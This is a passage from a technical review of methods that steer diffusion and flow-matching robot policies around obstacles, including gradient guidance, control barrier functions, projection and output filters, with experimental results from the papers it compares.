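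The guide can also be trained with the wrong loss. Diffuser, the planner of Janner and colleagues, trains its guide with a squared-error loss to predict a plan's total reward from a noisy version of the plan. Lee and Choi (2025) point out in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* that the predictor that minimizes this loss outputs the average reward of the possible plans, while exact guidance needs the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward.

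The difference can be large. Suppose that a half-denoised sample has two equally likely outcomes, with costs 0 and 10, and that λ = 1. The average cost is 5, but the exact value is −log(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.69, because later steps can still steer the sample to the zero-cost outcome. A guide trained on squared error would therefore rank this sample below one with a certain cost of 3, while exact guidance would rank it higher.

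Lee and Choi also prove that for some samples the resulting error in the gradient grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of values in the plan. That would make guidance especially difficult for long plans and arms with many joints. But they assume the finished plan is equally uncertain in every direction, which ignores what the trained model has learned about which plans are plausible, so the exact growth rate may not hold for a real policy.

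### Drift away from the training data

The policy network is trained only on demonstrations with noise added. At each noise level, these fill a small part of the space of possible samples, and the network's predictions are reliable only there. A guidance step can push the sample out of this region. The next noise prediction is then unreliable, the clean-action estimate computed from it is worse, and the sampler takes the next cost gradient at that worse estimate. The finished action may satisfy the cost function and still be jerky or miss the drawer handle.

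Lee and Choi call this manifold deviation and measure it in simulated mazes, where a plan that passes through a wall is clearly infeasible. In the largest maze, at least one of Diffuser's plans crossed a wall for 50% of start and goal pairs when they drew ten plans per pair, and for 66% when they drew thirty. These plans were conditioned only on the start and the goal, so a diffusion planner can produce plans unlike its training data even without guidance from a cost function. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of guidance.

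When Lee and Choi added guidance that penalized contact with the walls, the rates hardly changed, at 49% and 61%. They suspect that gradient methods struggle with constraints where a safe path can lie on either side of a wall. The averaging error is large in that situation.

### Repairs and what they cost

An early fix, *Constrained Diffusion with Trust Sampling* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the shortcut but limits how far the sampler follows it. The method takes several gradient steps at each noise level instead of one. It stops when the variance at that level indicates that the clean-action estimate is no longer trustworthy, or when the network predicts more noise than the level should contain, a sign that the sample has left the region covered by the network's training. This allows more correction where the estimate is good, and it needs no training.

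The extra gradient steps require more network calls, and the gradient still comes from the average action. On the shelf task of Bhattacharya and colleagues, the method achieved 53% safe success, compared with 32% for ordinary guidance, but used about 1,100 network calls per run instead of 240. On a task of steering around obstacles in two dimensions, it did worse than ordinary guidance, at 35% against 67%.

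*Integration Matters* also trains a function to scale the push according to the sample and the noise level. Scaling can correct a push that is too weak or too strong, but in the two-route example the gradient at the centre is zero, so scaling leaves it at zero.

Lee and Choi's method, LoMAP, addresses drift. After each guided step, it estimates the clean action, finds the five to twenty most similar demonstrations, and adds noise to them to match the sample's current noise level. It then finds the few directions in which these noisy demonstrations vary most and projects the sample onto the space those directions span. In the largest maze, LoMAP reduced the share of pairs with at least one wall-crossing plan from 50% to 35% with ten plans per pair, and from 66% to 38% with thirty. It also made plans for simulated walking and hopping robots, where Lee and Choi did use reward guidance, more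 physically consistent. On one dataset, the squared error between the planned next state and the state the simulator produced fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

LoMAP needs no training, but it needs the demonstrations at run time, which someone who has downloaded only the policy may not have, and it adds a search to the guided steps. Lee and Choi found that projecting only in the middle and late steps saves time and can work better. The projection also ignores the constraint. It pulls the sample towards what the demonstrators did, so if all the similar demonstrations pass through the spot where the glass now stands, the projection can undo the push from guidance. Lee and Choi acknowledge the more general problem that staying close to the data discourages new behaviour.

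Other repairs replace the shortcut with a better approximation of the exact term, as the trained network of Lu and colleagues does. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for such a network to learn from. They approximate the cost by a straight line around a reference action ā, and the possible finished actions by a bell curve with mean â₀ and variance σₖ². Then

log E[exp(−λL(a₀)) | aₖ] ≈ −λL(ā) − λ∇L(ā) · (â₀ − ā) + ½λ²σₖ²‖∇L(ā)‖²

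The last term accounts for the spread of possible actions, and the variance comes from the diffusion model's noise predictions, so the calculation needs no sampled futures. In the paper's application, L is the negative of a critic that also has to be trained. Over nine locomotion datasets, the method averaged 87.4 (100 matches an expert), compared with 86.6 for the method of Lu and colleagues and 77.5 for Diffuser. Better guidance may explain part of the lead over Diffuser, but the methods differ in other ways, and the scores measure reward rather than safety.

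Hu and colleagues also rescale the guided score to the length of the policy's own score, so guidance changes the direction of a step but not its size. On a simulated walking task, performance held up as they raised the guidance scale, but it fell quickly without the rescaling.

However, a single bell curve describes two separate routes poorly. With mean 0 and variance 1, it puts 38% of its probability inside the obstacle at |a| < 0.5, where the policy never goes. Averaging the costs of many actions drawn from such a curve doesn't solve the problem. Shen and colleagues explain that in high dimensions nearly all draws lie at about the same distance from the centre, on a thin shell that may contain no realistic action. Feng and colleagues derive an estimate from random samples that approaches the exact term as the number of samples grows, but a robot has time for only a few.

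Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, make sampled futures affordable by changing the policy. They work with stochastic interpolants, a family of generative models that includes both diffusion and flow matching, and prove that the exact correction to the sampler's motion is

2η(t) ∇ log u(a, t)

where η(t) sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds and u is the average of exp(−future cost) over the futures that could follow from action a. Their policy doesn't denoise a whole chunk at once. Each small step of the sampler produces the next command, so the computer can simulate a batch of short futures from the current command, average exp(−cost) over them, and trace the gradient back. In one version it simulates 64 futures of three steps each. Another version trains a critic to predict log u and skips the simulation.

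This restores the average over possible outcomes that the shortcut discards, but it doesn't consistently perform better. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, with eight fixed obstacles added, simulated futures gave 66.7% success at 18.5 milliseconds per step, while a simple force pushing away from obstacles gave 68.6% at 11.4 milliseconds. The best result, 74.3%, came from a critic that departs from the exact theory by predicting a rough measure of collision risk.

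On three simulated arm tasks with obstacles in the usual path, simulated futures succeeded in 45%, 50% and 51% of trials, compared with 71%, 58% and 51% for an ordinary chunk-based diffusion policy with gradient guidance. Results were more favourable to simulated futures on a real arm with moving obstacles, where they succeeded in 90%, 75% and 55% of trials in three settings, compared with 40%, 65% and 55% for the simple force. However, each setting had only 20 trials.

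Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the short look-ahead, since three or four steps are too few to find a long detour. They trace many of the remaining collisions to demonstrations that contained no suitable way around the obstacle, which even exact guidance cannot supply. The method also needs a policy trained to produce commands step by step in this way, so an engineer cannot add it to an existing policy that generates chunks.

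## How well does gradient guidance avoid obstacles on robots?

In robot tests, gradient guidance has ranged from near-perfect obstacle avoidance to almost complete failure. One of the best results comes from *COLSON* (2025), a diffusion policy that drives a mobile robot among pedestrians. In a simulated test with three oncoming pedestrians and walls, which its training had not prepared it for, the unguided robot hit a wall in 99.4% of runs. Gradient guidance away from the walls eliminated these collisions and raised the success rate from 0.6% to 97.2%. The robot hit a pedestrian in the other 2.8% of guided runs.

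Robot arms are harder to steer because they have several links that can hit something, and an arm that detours around a wine glass still has to reach its target, such as a drawer handle.

### From a camera image to a push on the arm

Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, steer two large vision-language-action models with costs defined in ordinary three-dimensional space. For obstacle avoidance, the procedure is:

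1. Build a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces) from depth images, or from several ordinary camera views that a neural network converts to 3D.
2. Delete the points that belong to the robot and to the objects it has to handle. Otherwise, guidance would push the gripper away from the thing it should grasp.
3. Sort the remaining points into a grid and compute a signed distance field from it.
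4. At each flow step, compute the clean-action estimate. A geometric model of the arm then predicts where a few "probe points", such as the hand, will be at each moment of the chunk.
5. Charge a cost of −log(distance) for every predicted position that comes too close to a surface (within 15 centimetres in the pick-and-place tasks).
6. Trace the gradient of the total cost back to the noisy action chunk, clip it, and subtract it from the policy's velocity.

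In the earlier notation for flows, and with α as the cap on the gradient, the guided step is

xₜ₊δ = xₜ + δ(v − λ · clip(∇L, α))

The gradient of −log(distance) has magnitude 1/distance, so the push is ten times stronger at one centimetre from a surface than at ten. The cap stops it from growing without limit near contact. Song and colleagues keep λ constant over the flow steps for stability, instead of using the theoretical factor (1 − t)/t.

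OmniGuide also chooses its starting noise by drawing several candidates, roughly denoising each and keeping the one with the lowest cost, so its overall gains do not come from the gradient alone. In an ablation, choosing the noise raised success by 8% and cut collisions by 18%, while the gradient raised success by 20% and cut collisions by 34%. Together they raised success by 26% and cut collisions by 46%.

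The most informative figures come from a simulated kitchen, where a Franka arm controlled by the GR00T N1.6 model had to turn a sink spout. The simulator supplied exact depth, so camera errors played no part. Song and colleagues ran 50 trials per setting and varied the number of probe points:

| Probe points | Task success | Episodes without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (unguided) | 76% | 8% |
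| Hand only | 84% | 14% |
| Two | 72% | 48% |
| Three | 66% | 58% |
| Five | 66% | 62% |

Protecting only the hand does little, because the rest of the arm still hits the furniture. Each additional protected point makes the arm safer, but the extra pushes interfere with the task. The benchmark counts a turned spout as a success even if the arm hit something, so we can only bound the rate of success without a collision. That rate was at most 8% without guidance and between 28% and 62% with five protected points. This is a clear improvement, but the arm still collided in 38% of episodes, even with perfect information about the obstacles.

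Song and colleagues then added errors to the depth images on the same task. At the highest error level, with a typical error of two centimetres at one metre, collision-free episodes rose from 48% to 74%, while task success fell from 72% to 48%. The errors made obstacles look thicker, which had the same effect as a wider safety margin.

OmniGuide guided π0.5 on a real Franka arm past a fixed barrier, an obstacle that appeared suddenly and a person blocking the way. It outperformed both the unguided policy and a planner that repaired the policy's finished trajectory. The planner had trouble repairing trajectories that were very unsafe. However, each task had only ten trials, and even ten without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

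The paper's headline figures are larger, with success rising from 28.7% to 82.4% and safety from 7.0% to 81.0%. The paper also covers tasks where guidance pulls the gripper towards a target, so the gain in success does not measure obstacle avoidance.

### Rewards written by a language model, and a guided humanoid

Each new situation needs its own cost function. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write it from a camera image and an instruction. Other networks first locate the relevant objects and reduce them to a few 3D points. The vision-language model then divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each stage that scores a proposed action chunk, for example by the distance between the gripper and a plate. The program uses only differentiable operations, so its gradient can steer the sampler. The vision-language model does not run at every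 denoising step.

VLS uses a reward gradient to steer a batch of samples at once. Early in denoising, an extra term pushes the samples apart to keep them varied. Later, the sampler copies those with high rewards and discards those with low ones. In an ablation with 50 episodes per task, removing the reward gradient reduced success almost to zero, while removing either the extra term or the resampling had a much smaller effect.

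In simulation, VLS raised the average success of a frozen version of π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8% on tasks with moved objects or changed instructions. On a real Franka arm, it succeeded in 69% of familiar tasks, 19 percentage points more than the unguided policy. With an unfamiliar mug, success rose from zero to 40%. Each real task had 20 trials, and grasping the right object counted as half a success. These tests show that a machine-written reward can redirect a frozen policy. However, Liu and colleagues did not measure collisions, so the results are little evidence of whether the arm would avoid knocking over a glass on its way to the right plate.

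*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applies guidance to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Its diffusion policy predicts the future positions of the robot's body parts along with its commands, so guidance can penalise those positions without a separate model of the body. Each body part is treated as a sphere, with a penalty of −log(clearance). For very small clearances, the penalty is quadratic instead, so its gradient stays finite and still pushes the body outwards if it is predicted to overlap the obstacle.

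The real robot walked to waypoints while avoiding obstacles, with a motion-capture system supplying their positions. This shows that the method can work on a humanoid, but Liao and colleagues give no collision rate, so we don't know how reliably it avoids obstacles. They also tested whether guidance could make the robot follow joystick commands. Over 50 runs, it did so in 80% when the policy represented the body by the positions of its parts, and in none when the policy used joint angles, even after careful tuning. They suspect that small errors in joint angles add up along each limb, and that guidance pushes an already fragile policy further from its training data.

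Liao and colleagues also found that the policy can fail to switch skills if the one it needs is too different from its current one. A walking robot might therefore not start crawling when a low bar blocks its way.

### Blocked routes and tests by rivals

Guidance does much worse in some tests by researchers proposing an alternative. In *RA-DP*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies to move a simulated hand to a target, then added a sphere as an obstacle. A standard diffusion policy with gradient guidance reached the target without a collision in 15% of 60 trials with a fixed sphere and 10% of 20 trials with a moving one. Their own policy, which can replan after every denoising step but needs special training, succeeded in 63.3% and 45% of these trials.

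Ye and colleagues report that the standard policy often came too close to the fixed sphere before reacting, and the gradient was then so large that the predicted actions diverged. Their cost function is nearly flat far from the sphere and very steep near it, and the usual shortcut handles such functions badly. They also used the same cost settings for both policies, which may have suited their own policy better. The test had no unguided run for comparison, so it does not show how much guidance helped.

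The difference was larger on a real Franka arm. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in the path of policies that had learned four tasks, such as pouring and putting a sock in a drawer. Without obstacles, the policies succeeded in 13 to 20 of 20 trials per task. With obstacles, one unguided policy completed 4 of 140 trials (20 in each of seven scenarios) without a collision, and another completed none. An earlier guidance method raised the first policy's score only to 8, while the new method raised the second's to 105.

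Both methods use the gradient of an obstacle cost, but they steer policies with different outputs. The first policy outputs absolute hand positions, and guidance pushes each position separately. If only the tenth position in a chunk lies inside an obstacle, only that position moves, which puts a kink in the path. The second policy outputs small displacements that add up to a path. The tenth position depends on the first ten displacements, so guidance pushes all ten equally. The shift in position then grows by one unit per step, reaches ten units at the tenth position and stays at ten afterwards, so the path bends gradually around the obstacle.

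This could partly explain why results vary so much between studies. In Song and colleagues' kitchen experiments, GR00T also outputs displacements, so backpropagating through their sum spreads each correction in the same way.

The table shows how often the robot completed its task without a collision. The range for Song and colleagues is the bound calculated above. The figures for Jiang and colleagues come from their baseline, an ordinary chunk-based policy.

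| Test | Robot | Usual route | Trials | Unguided | Guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, five probe points | Simulated arm | Passable, with contact | 50 | At most 8% | 28–62% |
| Jiang and colleagues, three tasks | Simulated arm | Blocked | 100 per task | – | 51–71% |
| Ye and colleagues, fixed sphere | Simulated arm | Sphere placed at random | 60 | – | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, absolute positions | Real arm | Blocked | 140 | 3% | 6% |
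| Wang and colleagues, displacements | Real arm | Blocked | 140 | 0% | 75% |

The 75% success rate came under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues measured the obstacles by hand, kept them still and deliberately recorded demonstrations that took different routes. Success also fell as obstacles were added, from 18 of 20 trials with one to 8 of 20 with four.

Variety in the demonstrations matters most when the usual route is blocked. *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025) tested a navigation policy on a simulated wheeled robot and a real four-legged one. The policy had not learned to pass obstacles on different sides, and guidance worked no better than filtering its output. In cluttered scenes, the robot often dodged the obstacles but lost sight of its goal. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar split in their guided policies' failures. Some runs ended in a collision because the guidance was too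 weak, and others ended with the task unfinished because the guidance worked against it.

### Setting the strength and the starting step

The guidance scale has to suit both the cost function and the task. Song and colleagues used 0.05 for pick-and-place and 0.3 for the sink spout. On a pick-and-place task, increasing the scale made the arm safer, but too large a scale made it complete the task less often. Success changed slowly over a wide range of scales, so the exact value was not critical. When they combined the push away from obstacles with a pull towards a target, making either too strong could make the other less effective.

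Wang and colleagues chose a new guidance scale for every scenario. This is a weakness when a robot meets an unfamiliar obstacle, because nobody can run trial collisions first to tune the scale. *SWAP* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the need for this tuning as a reason to choose among a humanoid policy's samples instead, but reports no collision rates for gradient guidance.

VLS adjusts the scale during the task. With R₁ as the reward of the first chunk in a stage and Rₜ as that of the latest chunk, it sets

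λₜ = λ_max · sigmoid(1 − Rₜ/R₁)

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The scale starts at half its maximum and falls to 27% of the maximum when the reward doubles, leaving the policy freer to make fine movements. This works only if rewards are positive. If the language model writes the reward as a negative distance, halving the distance raises the scale to 62%, the opposite of what the formula is for.

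Guidance can also start too late. *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (Kaplan and Erkent, 2026) tested this on 1,800 simulated problems for a Franka arm. The model plans a path between known start and end positions in 256 denoising steps. Guiding only the last 32 steps solved 90.9% of the problems, while guiding all of them solved 96.2%. An adaptive rule, which waits to start guidance until the costs of parallel samples are most evenly spread, solved 96.9%, about 12 more problems than guiding every step.

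Kaplan and Erkent also compared gradients taken at the clean-action estimate, which gave 96.9%, with gradients taken at the noisy sample, which gave 91.4%. Early guidance evidently helps even though early estimates are unreliable, perhaps because it leaves more steps to correct the path. But their planner generates 500 paths per problem and picks a collision-free one, so these figures would not show any harm that early guidance does to individual samples. A robot policy that generates one chunk has no other samples to choose from.

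### Time per decision

OmniGuide lowers the control rate from 30 to about 15 cycles per second on a high-end graphics card, which adds roughly 33 milliseconds per cycle. On a laptop, Wang and colleagues' method lowers the rate from 4.10 to 2.16 decisions per second, which adds about 220 milliseconds per decision. Their arm can tolerate this delay because it carries out one command per second and eight commands per chunk. The much smaller humanoid policy in *BeyondMimic* needs about 20 milliseconds for all 20 guided steps on a laptop graphics card.

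VLS needs more computation because it processes a batch of samples and, with a diffusion policy, applies the reward gradient four times per denoising step. Liu and colleagues list the computing time as a limitation. Larger batches raise the success rate but also increase the delay.

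## Can barrier functions and projections turn guidance into a guarantee?

Barrier functions and projections can guarantee that a planned path satisfies a constraint, which gradient guidance cannot. It is harder to guarantee that the robot's actual motion satisfies it, and the proofs that cover motion depend on accurate information about obstacles. Some methods guarantee only that the constraint holds on average over many samples, so many individual runs can still break it.

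### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b gives each state x of the robot a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The robot's commands must then satisfy a condition on how fast this number falls:

db/dt ≥ −α(b(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(b) = γb, where γ is a positive constant. b can fall quickly when the robot is far inside the safe set but cannot fall at the boundary, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

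Suppose the gripper moves straight towards the wine glass and must stay at least 5 centimetres away from it. Let b be the distance to the glass minus 5 centimetres, and let γ be 2 per second. When b is 20 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second, and when b is 5 centimetres, at up to 10. Even if the gripper always moves at the maximum allowed speed, b falls from 20 centimetres to 2.7 after one second and never reaches zero. If someone pushes the glass so that the gripper is 1 centimetre inside the margin, the condition requires it to back away at 2 centimetres per second or more.

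For a plan made of separate time steps, the condition becomes

b(xₙ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ) · b(xₙ)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step. With κ = 0.1, a gripper with 20 centimetres to spare must have at least 18 after one step and 16.2 after two. With κ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe, so the gripper could arrive at the margin at full speed.

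Both conditions assume that the robot can satisfy them. If a gripper needs ten centimetres to brake, b must depend on speed as well as distance.

### A barrier during denoising

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the condition to the denoising process instead of the robot's motion. They start from Diffuser, which denoises a whole plan at once. As the noise disappears, each position in the plan moves from a random starting point to its final place. Let v be the velocity at which the ordinary denoising step would move a position x. SafeDiffuser replaces v with the velocity u that solves

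minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(x) · u ≥ −γb(x)

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. With a single constraint, the solution has a formula. If v already meets the condition, u equals v. Otherwise,

u = v + ∇b(x) · (−γb(x) − ∇b(x) · v) / ‖∇b(x)‖²

Like gradient guidance, the correction pushes along a gradient, but the formula sets its strength at every step, so there is no guidance scale to tune.

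Xiao and colleagues prove that if the condition holds throughout denoising, the finished plan satisfies the constraint "with almost probability 1". This applies to each plan, not only to the average. The constraint must have a continuous gradient, and the sampler must take many small steps. It needs many because the random starting positions often lie inside an obstacle, and up to e^(−γn) of the initial violation can remain after n steps. With γ = 0.2, that limit is practically zero after 256 steps but 14% after ten, the number many robot policies use. A larger γ removes the violation sooner, but the position then jumps almost straight to the boundary, much as it would with projection.

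The theorem covers only the positions at the plan's time steps, so the path could still clip a thin obstacle between them. It also doesn't cover how well the robot follows the plan. Xiao and colleagues suggest a separate low-level controller for the gaps between time steps and list the move from planning to control as future work.

The condition can also trap a plan. Once a position is outside the obstacle, it can never move inside, even early in denoising when the plan is still mostly noise. If some positions start to the left of the glass and others to the right, ordinary denoising would gather them all on one side. Some would have to cross the glass to get there, but the barrier stops them at the edge of the glass, and the finished path may be broken or badly bent.

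Xiao and colleagues offer two variants that let positions cross an obstacle early on. The relaxed version adds slack to the condition, penalizes its use, and reduces the permitted slack to zero by the end of denoising. It may then need extra denoising steps to repair the plan. The time-varying version replaces b(x) ≥ 0 with b(x) ≥ c, where c starts low enough for the initial noise to count as safe and rises to zero.

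In simulated mazes with added obstacles, plans from the basic version met the constraints to within rounding error, while both plain Diffuser and gradient guidance clearly violated them. The basic version's task score was 0.77, compared with 1.02 for plain Diffuser and 0.50 for gradient guidance. The time-varying version scored 0.81, but scores varied too much between runs to show that it was better than the basic version. The quadratic program raised the time per denoising step from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds. At 256 steps, one plan would take about 27 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that replans every second.

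### A guidance scale that adjusts during sampling

Solving an optimization problem at every step takes a lot of computation. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, compares three ways to enforce a constraint on a trained model, two of which avoid solving such a problem. They write the constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, where x is now the whole plan, and look for the distribution closest to the model's own that satisfies the constraint on average. This is a tilted distribution with g as the cost. The constraint determines the guidance scale λ, so the engineer does not have to choose it.

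The first sampler uses projection, moving the noisy plan to the nearest point of the safe set after each ordinary denoising step. Every sample then satisfies the constraint at every step, as long as the computer finds the nearest point. In a two-dimensional example with a circular obstacle, most of the projected samples ended up on the obstacle's edge, while samples from the other two methods spread out more. A robot following a plan along the edge would have no room for error.

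The second is called the primal-dual method. It takes a guided step and then updates λ, which optimization theory calls a multiplier:

xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + (βₖ/2) · (∇ log pₖ(xₖ) − λₖ∇g(xₖ)) + √βₖ · z

λₖ₋₁ = max(0, λₖ + η · E[g(xₖ)])

Here E is the average over samples and η is a step size. While the constraint fails on average, λ grows and the push gets stronger. Once the constraint holds with a margin, λ shrinks, but never below zero.

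The third sampler, the augmented Lagrangian method, also adds a penalty on the square of the average violation, with a weight ρₖ that increases at every step. When the constraint fails, the factor in front of ∇g becomes λₖ + ρₖE[g(xₖ)], so a large violation leads to a strong push even before λ has grown.

For the last two samplers, the proof guarantees the constraint only on average, not for each plan. In the speed-limit example above, the mean speed was already below the limit of 1.2 metres per second. The constraint g(v) = v − 1.2 therefore holds on average and λ stays at zero, but the robot still breaks the limit in 15.9% of decisions. If the policy's mean speed were 1.4 metres per second, λ would rise to 5 and bring the mean down to exactly 1.2, but half of the decisions would still break the limit.

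Zhang and colleagues note that averaging only the violations, max(0, g), solves this in principle, because that average is zero only if violations have zero probability. But λ can then only grow, and as in the speed-limit example, no finite λ is enough for a policy that gives every speed some probability. The convergence proof also assumes accurate scores and a number of denoising steps that goes to infinity, so it doesn't apply to a sampler that stops after ten steps.

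The methods did better in practice than this might suggest. Zhang and colleagues added obstacles to two simulated mazes and summed the violation along each plan, averaged over ten random environments:

| Sampler | Violation, small maze | Seconds per step | Violation, large maze | Seconds per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuser, unconstrained | 7.316 | 0.0016 | 12.400 | 0.0022 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0.1208 | 0 | 0.2219 |
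| Projection | 0 | 0.0107 | 0 | 0.0083 |
| Primal-dual | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 0.069 | 0.0028 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.002 | 0.0018 | 0.033 | 0.0029 |

The two multiplier methods removed more than 99% of the violation and ran roughly 70 to 80 times faster than SafeDiffuser. Their steps took 6 to 13% longer than unconstrained steps in the small maze and about 30% longer in the large one. Projection was also fairly quick in the mazes, but on a simulated hopping robot with a limit on a joint's speed it took 0.93 seconds per step, compared with 0.003 seconds for the multiplier methods. In the small maze, SafeDiffuser moved the plans about four times as far from the unconstrained ones as the other methods did.

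These figures describe plans. When Zhang and colleagues executed plans on simulated robots, even plans with no violations led to some during the motion.

### Constraining only the finished plan

Both SafeDiffuser and step-by-step projection impose the constraint on noisy samples, although only the finished plan has to satisfy it. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, argue that this pulls samples away from what the model has learned. Their method works as follows:

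1. Take an ordinary denoising step.
2. Compute the clean-action estimate x̂₀ of the new sample.
3. Find the safe plan x* closest to x̂₀. The solver can also take a soft cost into account, such as path length.
4. Shift the noisy sample by √ᾱₖ · (x* − x̂₀) and continue.
5. After the last step, return x* itself.

In their maze and arm experiments, Giaretta and colleagues corrected the sample only during the second half of the 32 denoising steps, when the clean-action estimate is more reliable.

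Whenever the solver finds a safe plan at the last step, DiRecT outputs that plan, so the output is safe. Any sampler that ends with a successful projection has the same guarantee. The earlier corrections make it easier for the last one to succeed. In a test with 20 simulated robots on a shared floor and a tight speed limit, projecting only once at the end produced almost no plans that met all the constraints, while DiRecT met them in 95% of plans. In the other 5%, the solver evidently ran out of iterations before it found a safe plan, so the guarantee did not apply.

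The comparison most relevant to robot arms uses a simulated task called D3IL avoiding, in which the gripper has to pass six pillars on its way to a target line. The model had learned to avoid the pillars from demonstrations. Giaretta and colleagues then enlarged one pillar and closed off two regions at the sides. They ran each method 100 times:

| Sampler | Stayed safe | Reached the target | Sampling time (s) |
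| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 6% | 96% | 0.22 |
| "Classifier guidance" | 0% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Cost gradient at the clean-action estimate | 88% | 98% | 6.62 |
| Projection during denoising | 77% | 97% | 1.37 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 22% | 84% | 4.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic version | 37% | 82% | 18.89 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |

The method labelled "classifier guidance" contains no classifier. It uses the gradient of a violation cost without first estimating the clean action, so it apparently evaluates the cost at the noisy sample. The comparison between 0% and 88% therefore concerns where to evaluate a cost, and it provides no evidence about a classifier trained on noisy actions.

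The gap is hard to interpret even as evidence about where to evaluate the cost. The method never reached the target, although the unguided model did so in 96% of runs, so the guidance must have wrecked the policy's behaviour, possibly because the guidance scale was unsuitable. In the broader of two mazes that Giaretta and colleagues tested, the same two methods performed almost equally badly, with 3% and 4% of runs free of collisions. Where the cost was evaluated also made far less difference to Kaplan and Erkent's motion planner.

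The safe success rate, which differs from the safety column, is between 86% and 88% for the cost gradient at the clean-action estimate and 100% for DiRecT. However, 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

DiRecT's lead over the other constrained samplers may be partly due to the set-up. Giaretta and colleagues required every constrained method to follow a simple model of the robot's dynamics as well, and they had to adapt the competing samplers to a different kind of diffusion model. The primal-dual method became so unstable on the arm task that its plans sometimes crashed the simulator. In the broader maze, none of the augmented Lagrangian plans was safe, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported near-zero violations in their own mazes.

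The maze results also show that a safe plan does not guarantee a safe run. In the broader maze, every plan from projection, the primal-dual method and all three versions of SafeDiffuser avoided the added obstacles. When the simulated robot tried to follow those plans, it avoided the obstacles in 22% of runs with projection, 17% with the primal-dual method and between 4% and 52% with the SafeDiffuser versions. DiRecT's plans were also all safe, and the robot avoided the obstacles in 97% of runs. Giaretta and colleagues found that the other methods had often met the constraint by routing the plan through the maze's own walls, where the robot could not follow. The model had learned to avoid walls from its training data, but the constraint covered only the added obstacles, and the corrections overrode what the model had learned.

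DiRecT took 18 seconds per plan in this maze and 98 in a narrower one, so it is fast enough for a robot only when the plan is short and the constraints are simple.

### Filtering the finished action

An output filter applies the barrier condition to the robot's motion after the policy has finished sampling. The filter in *VLSA*, called AEGIS, works on top of π0.5. A vision-language model first identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds it in the camera image, and depth cameras capture it as a cloud of 3D points. AEGIS discards outlying points, encloses the rest in an ellipsoid and models the gripper as a second ellipsoid. The barrier function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids.

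At each control step, the filter takes the policy's command u_policy and solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

A policy command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. The factor of 10 is per second and the controller runs 20 times a second, so the gripper may close up to about half of the remaining gap in each step. Solving the problem takes about 0.4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the policy's own running time.

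The theorem in *VLSA* guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle in any run, provided the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In 1,600 simulated benchmark episodes, the AEGIS filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 19% to 78%, and task success from 51% to 68%. Success rose because the unfiltered arm knocked over obstacles, which often then blocked or covered the object it had to pick up. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision was somewhere between 46% and 68% with the filter, compared with at most 19% without it.

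Collisions occurred in 22% of episodes despite the theorem. *VLSA* attributes them to failures of its assumptions. The vision-language model sometimes picks the wrong object, or the detector finds the wrong region. The ellipsoid can also be too small, because AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove noise, and some of those points may belong to the obstacle. In other episodes a different part of the arm hit something, because the filter protects only the gripper. In the runs *VLSA* plots, the barrier function never fell below zero, so the controller kept the two ellipsoids apart even if the real objects were not always inside them.

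Some runs avoided the obstacle and then failed the task. The filter had pushed the gripper higher or farther to the side than it had been in any demonstration, and the policy behaved erratically from there.

### Slowing down along the policy's own path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this problem by never changing the path. Their filter, PACS, changes only how fast the arm moves along it. It first turns the action chunk into a smooth trajectory that passes through all the commanded positions and respects the arm's limits on speed and acceleration. Up to 1,000 times a second, it then does the following:

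1. Take the next short piece of the trajectory and add an emergency stop along the same path.
2. Compute every place that the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking errors.
3. Compute every place that a nearby person could reach in the same time, given limits on human speed and acceleration, the sensor's delay and its measurement error.
4. If the two regions don't overlap while the arm is moving, execute the short piece. Otherwise, execute the emergency stop from the last check that succeeded.

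The arm can therefore always make a stop that has already passed the check. If it starts in a safe state and the assumed limits are correct, it will never be moving when it touches a person. This guarantee holds for every run and covers moving obstacles, though a person can still walk into a stopped arm. For tasks that require contact, PACS instead limits the arm's kinetic energy at the moment of touch, for example to 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.001 joules near the eye.

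Römer and colleagues tested a diffusion policy on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to a printed face. They also tested a small flow-matching model on the handover. They ran 30 trials with the filter and 30 without it in each of these four tests. The policies completed 79% of trials without the filter and 80% with it. They broke a safety limit in every trial without the filter and in none with it.

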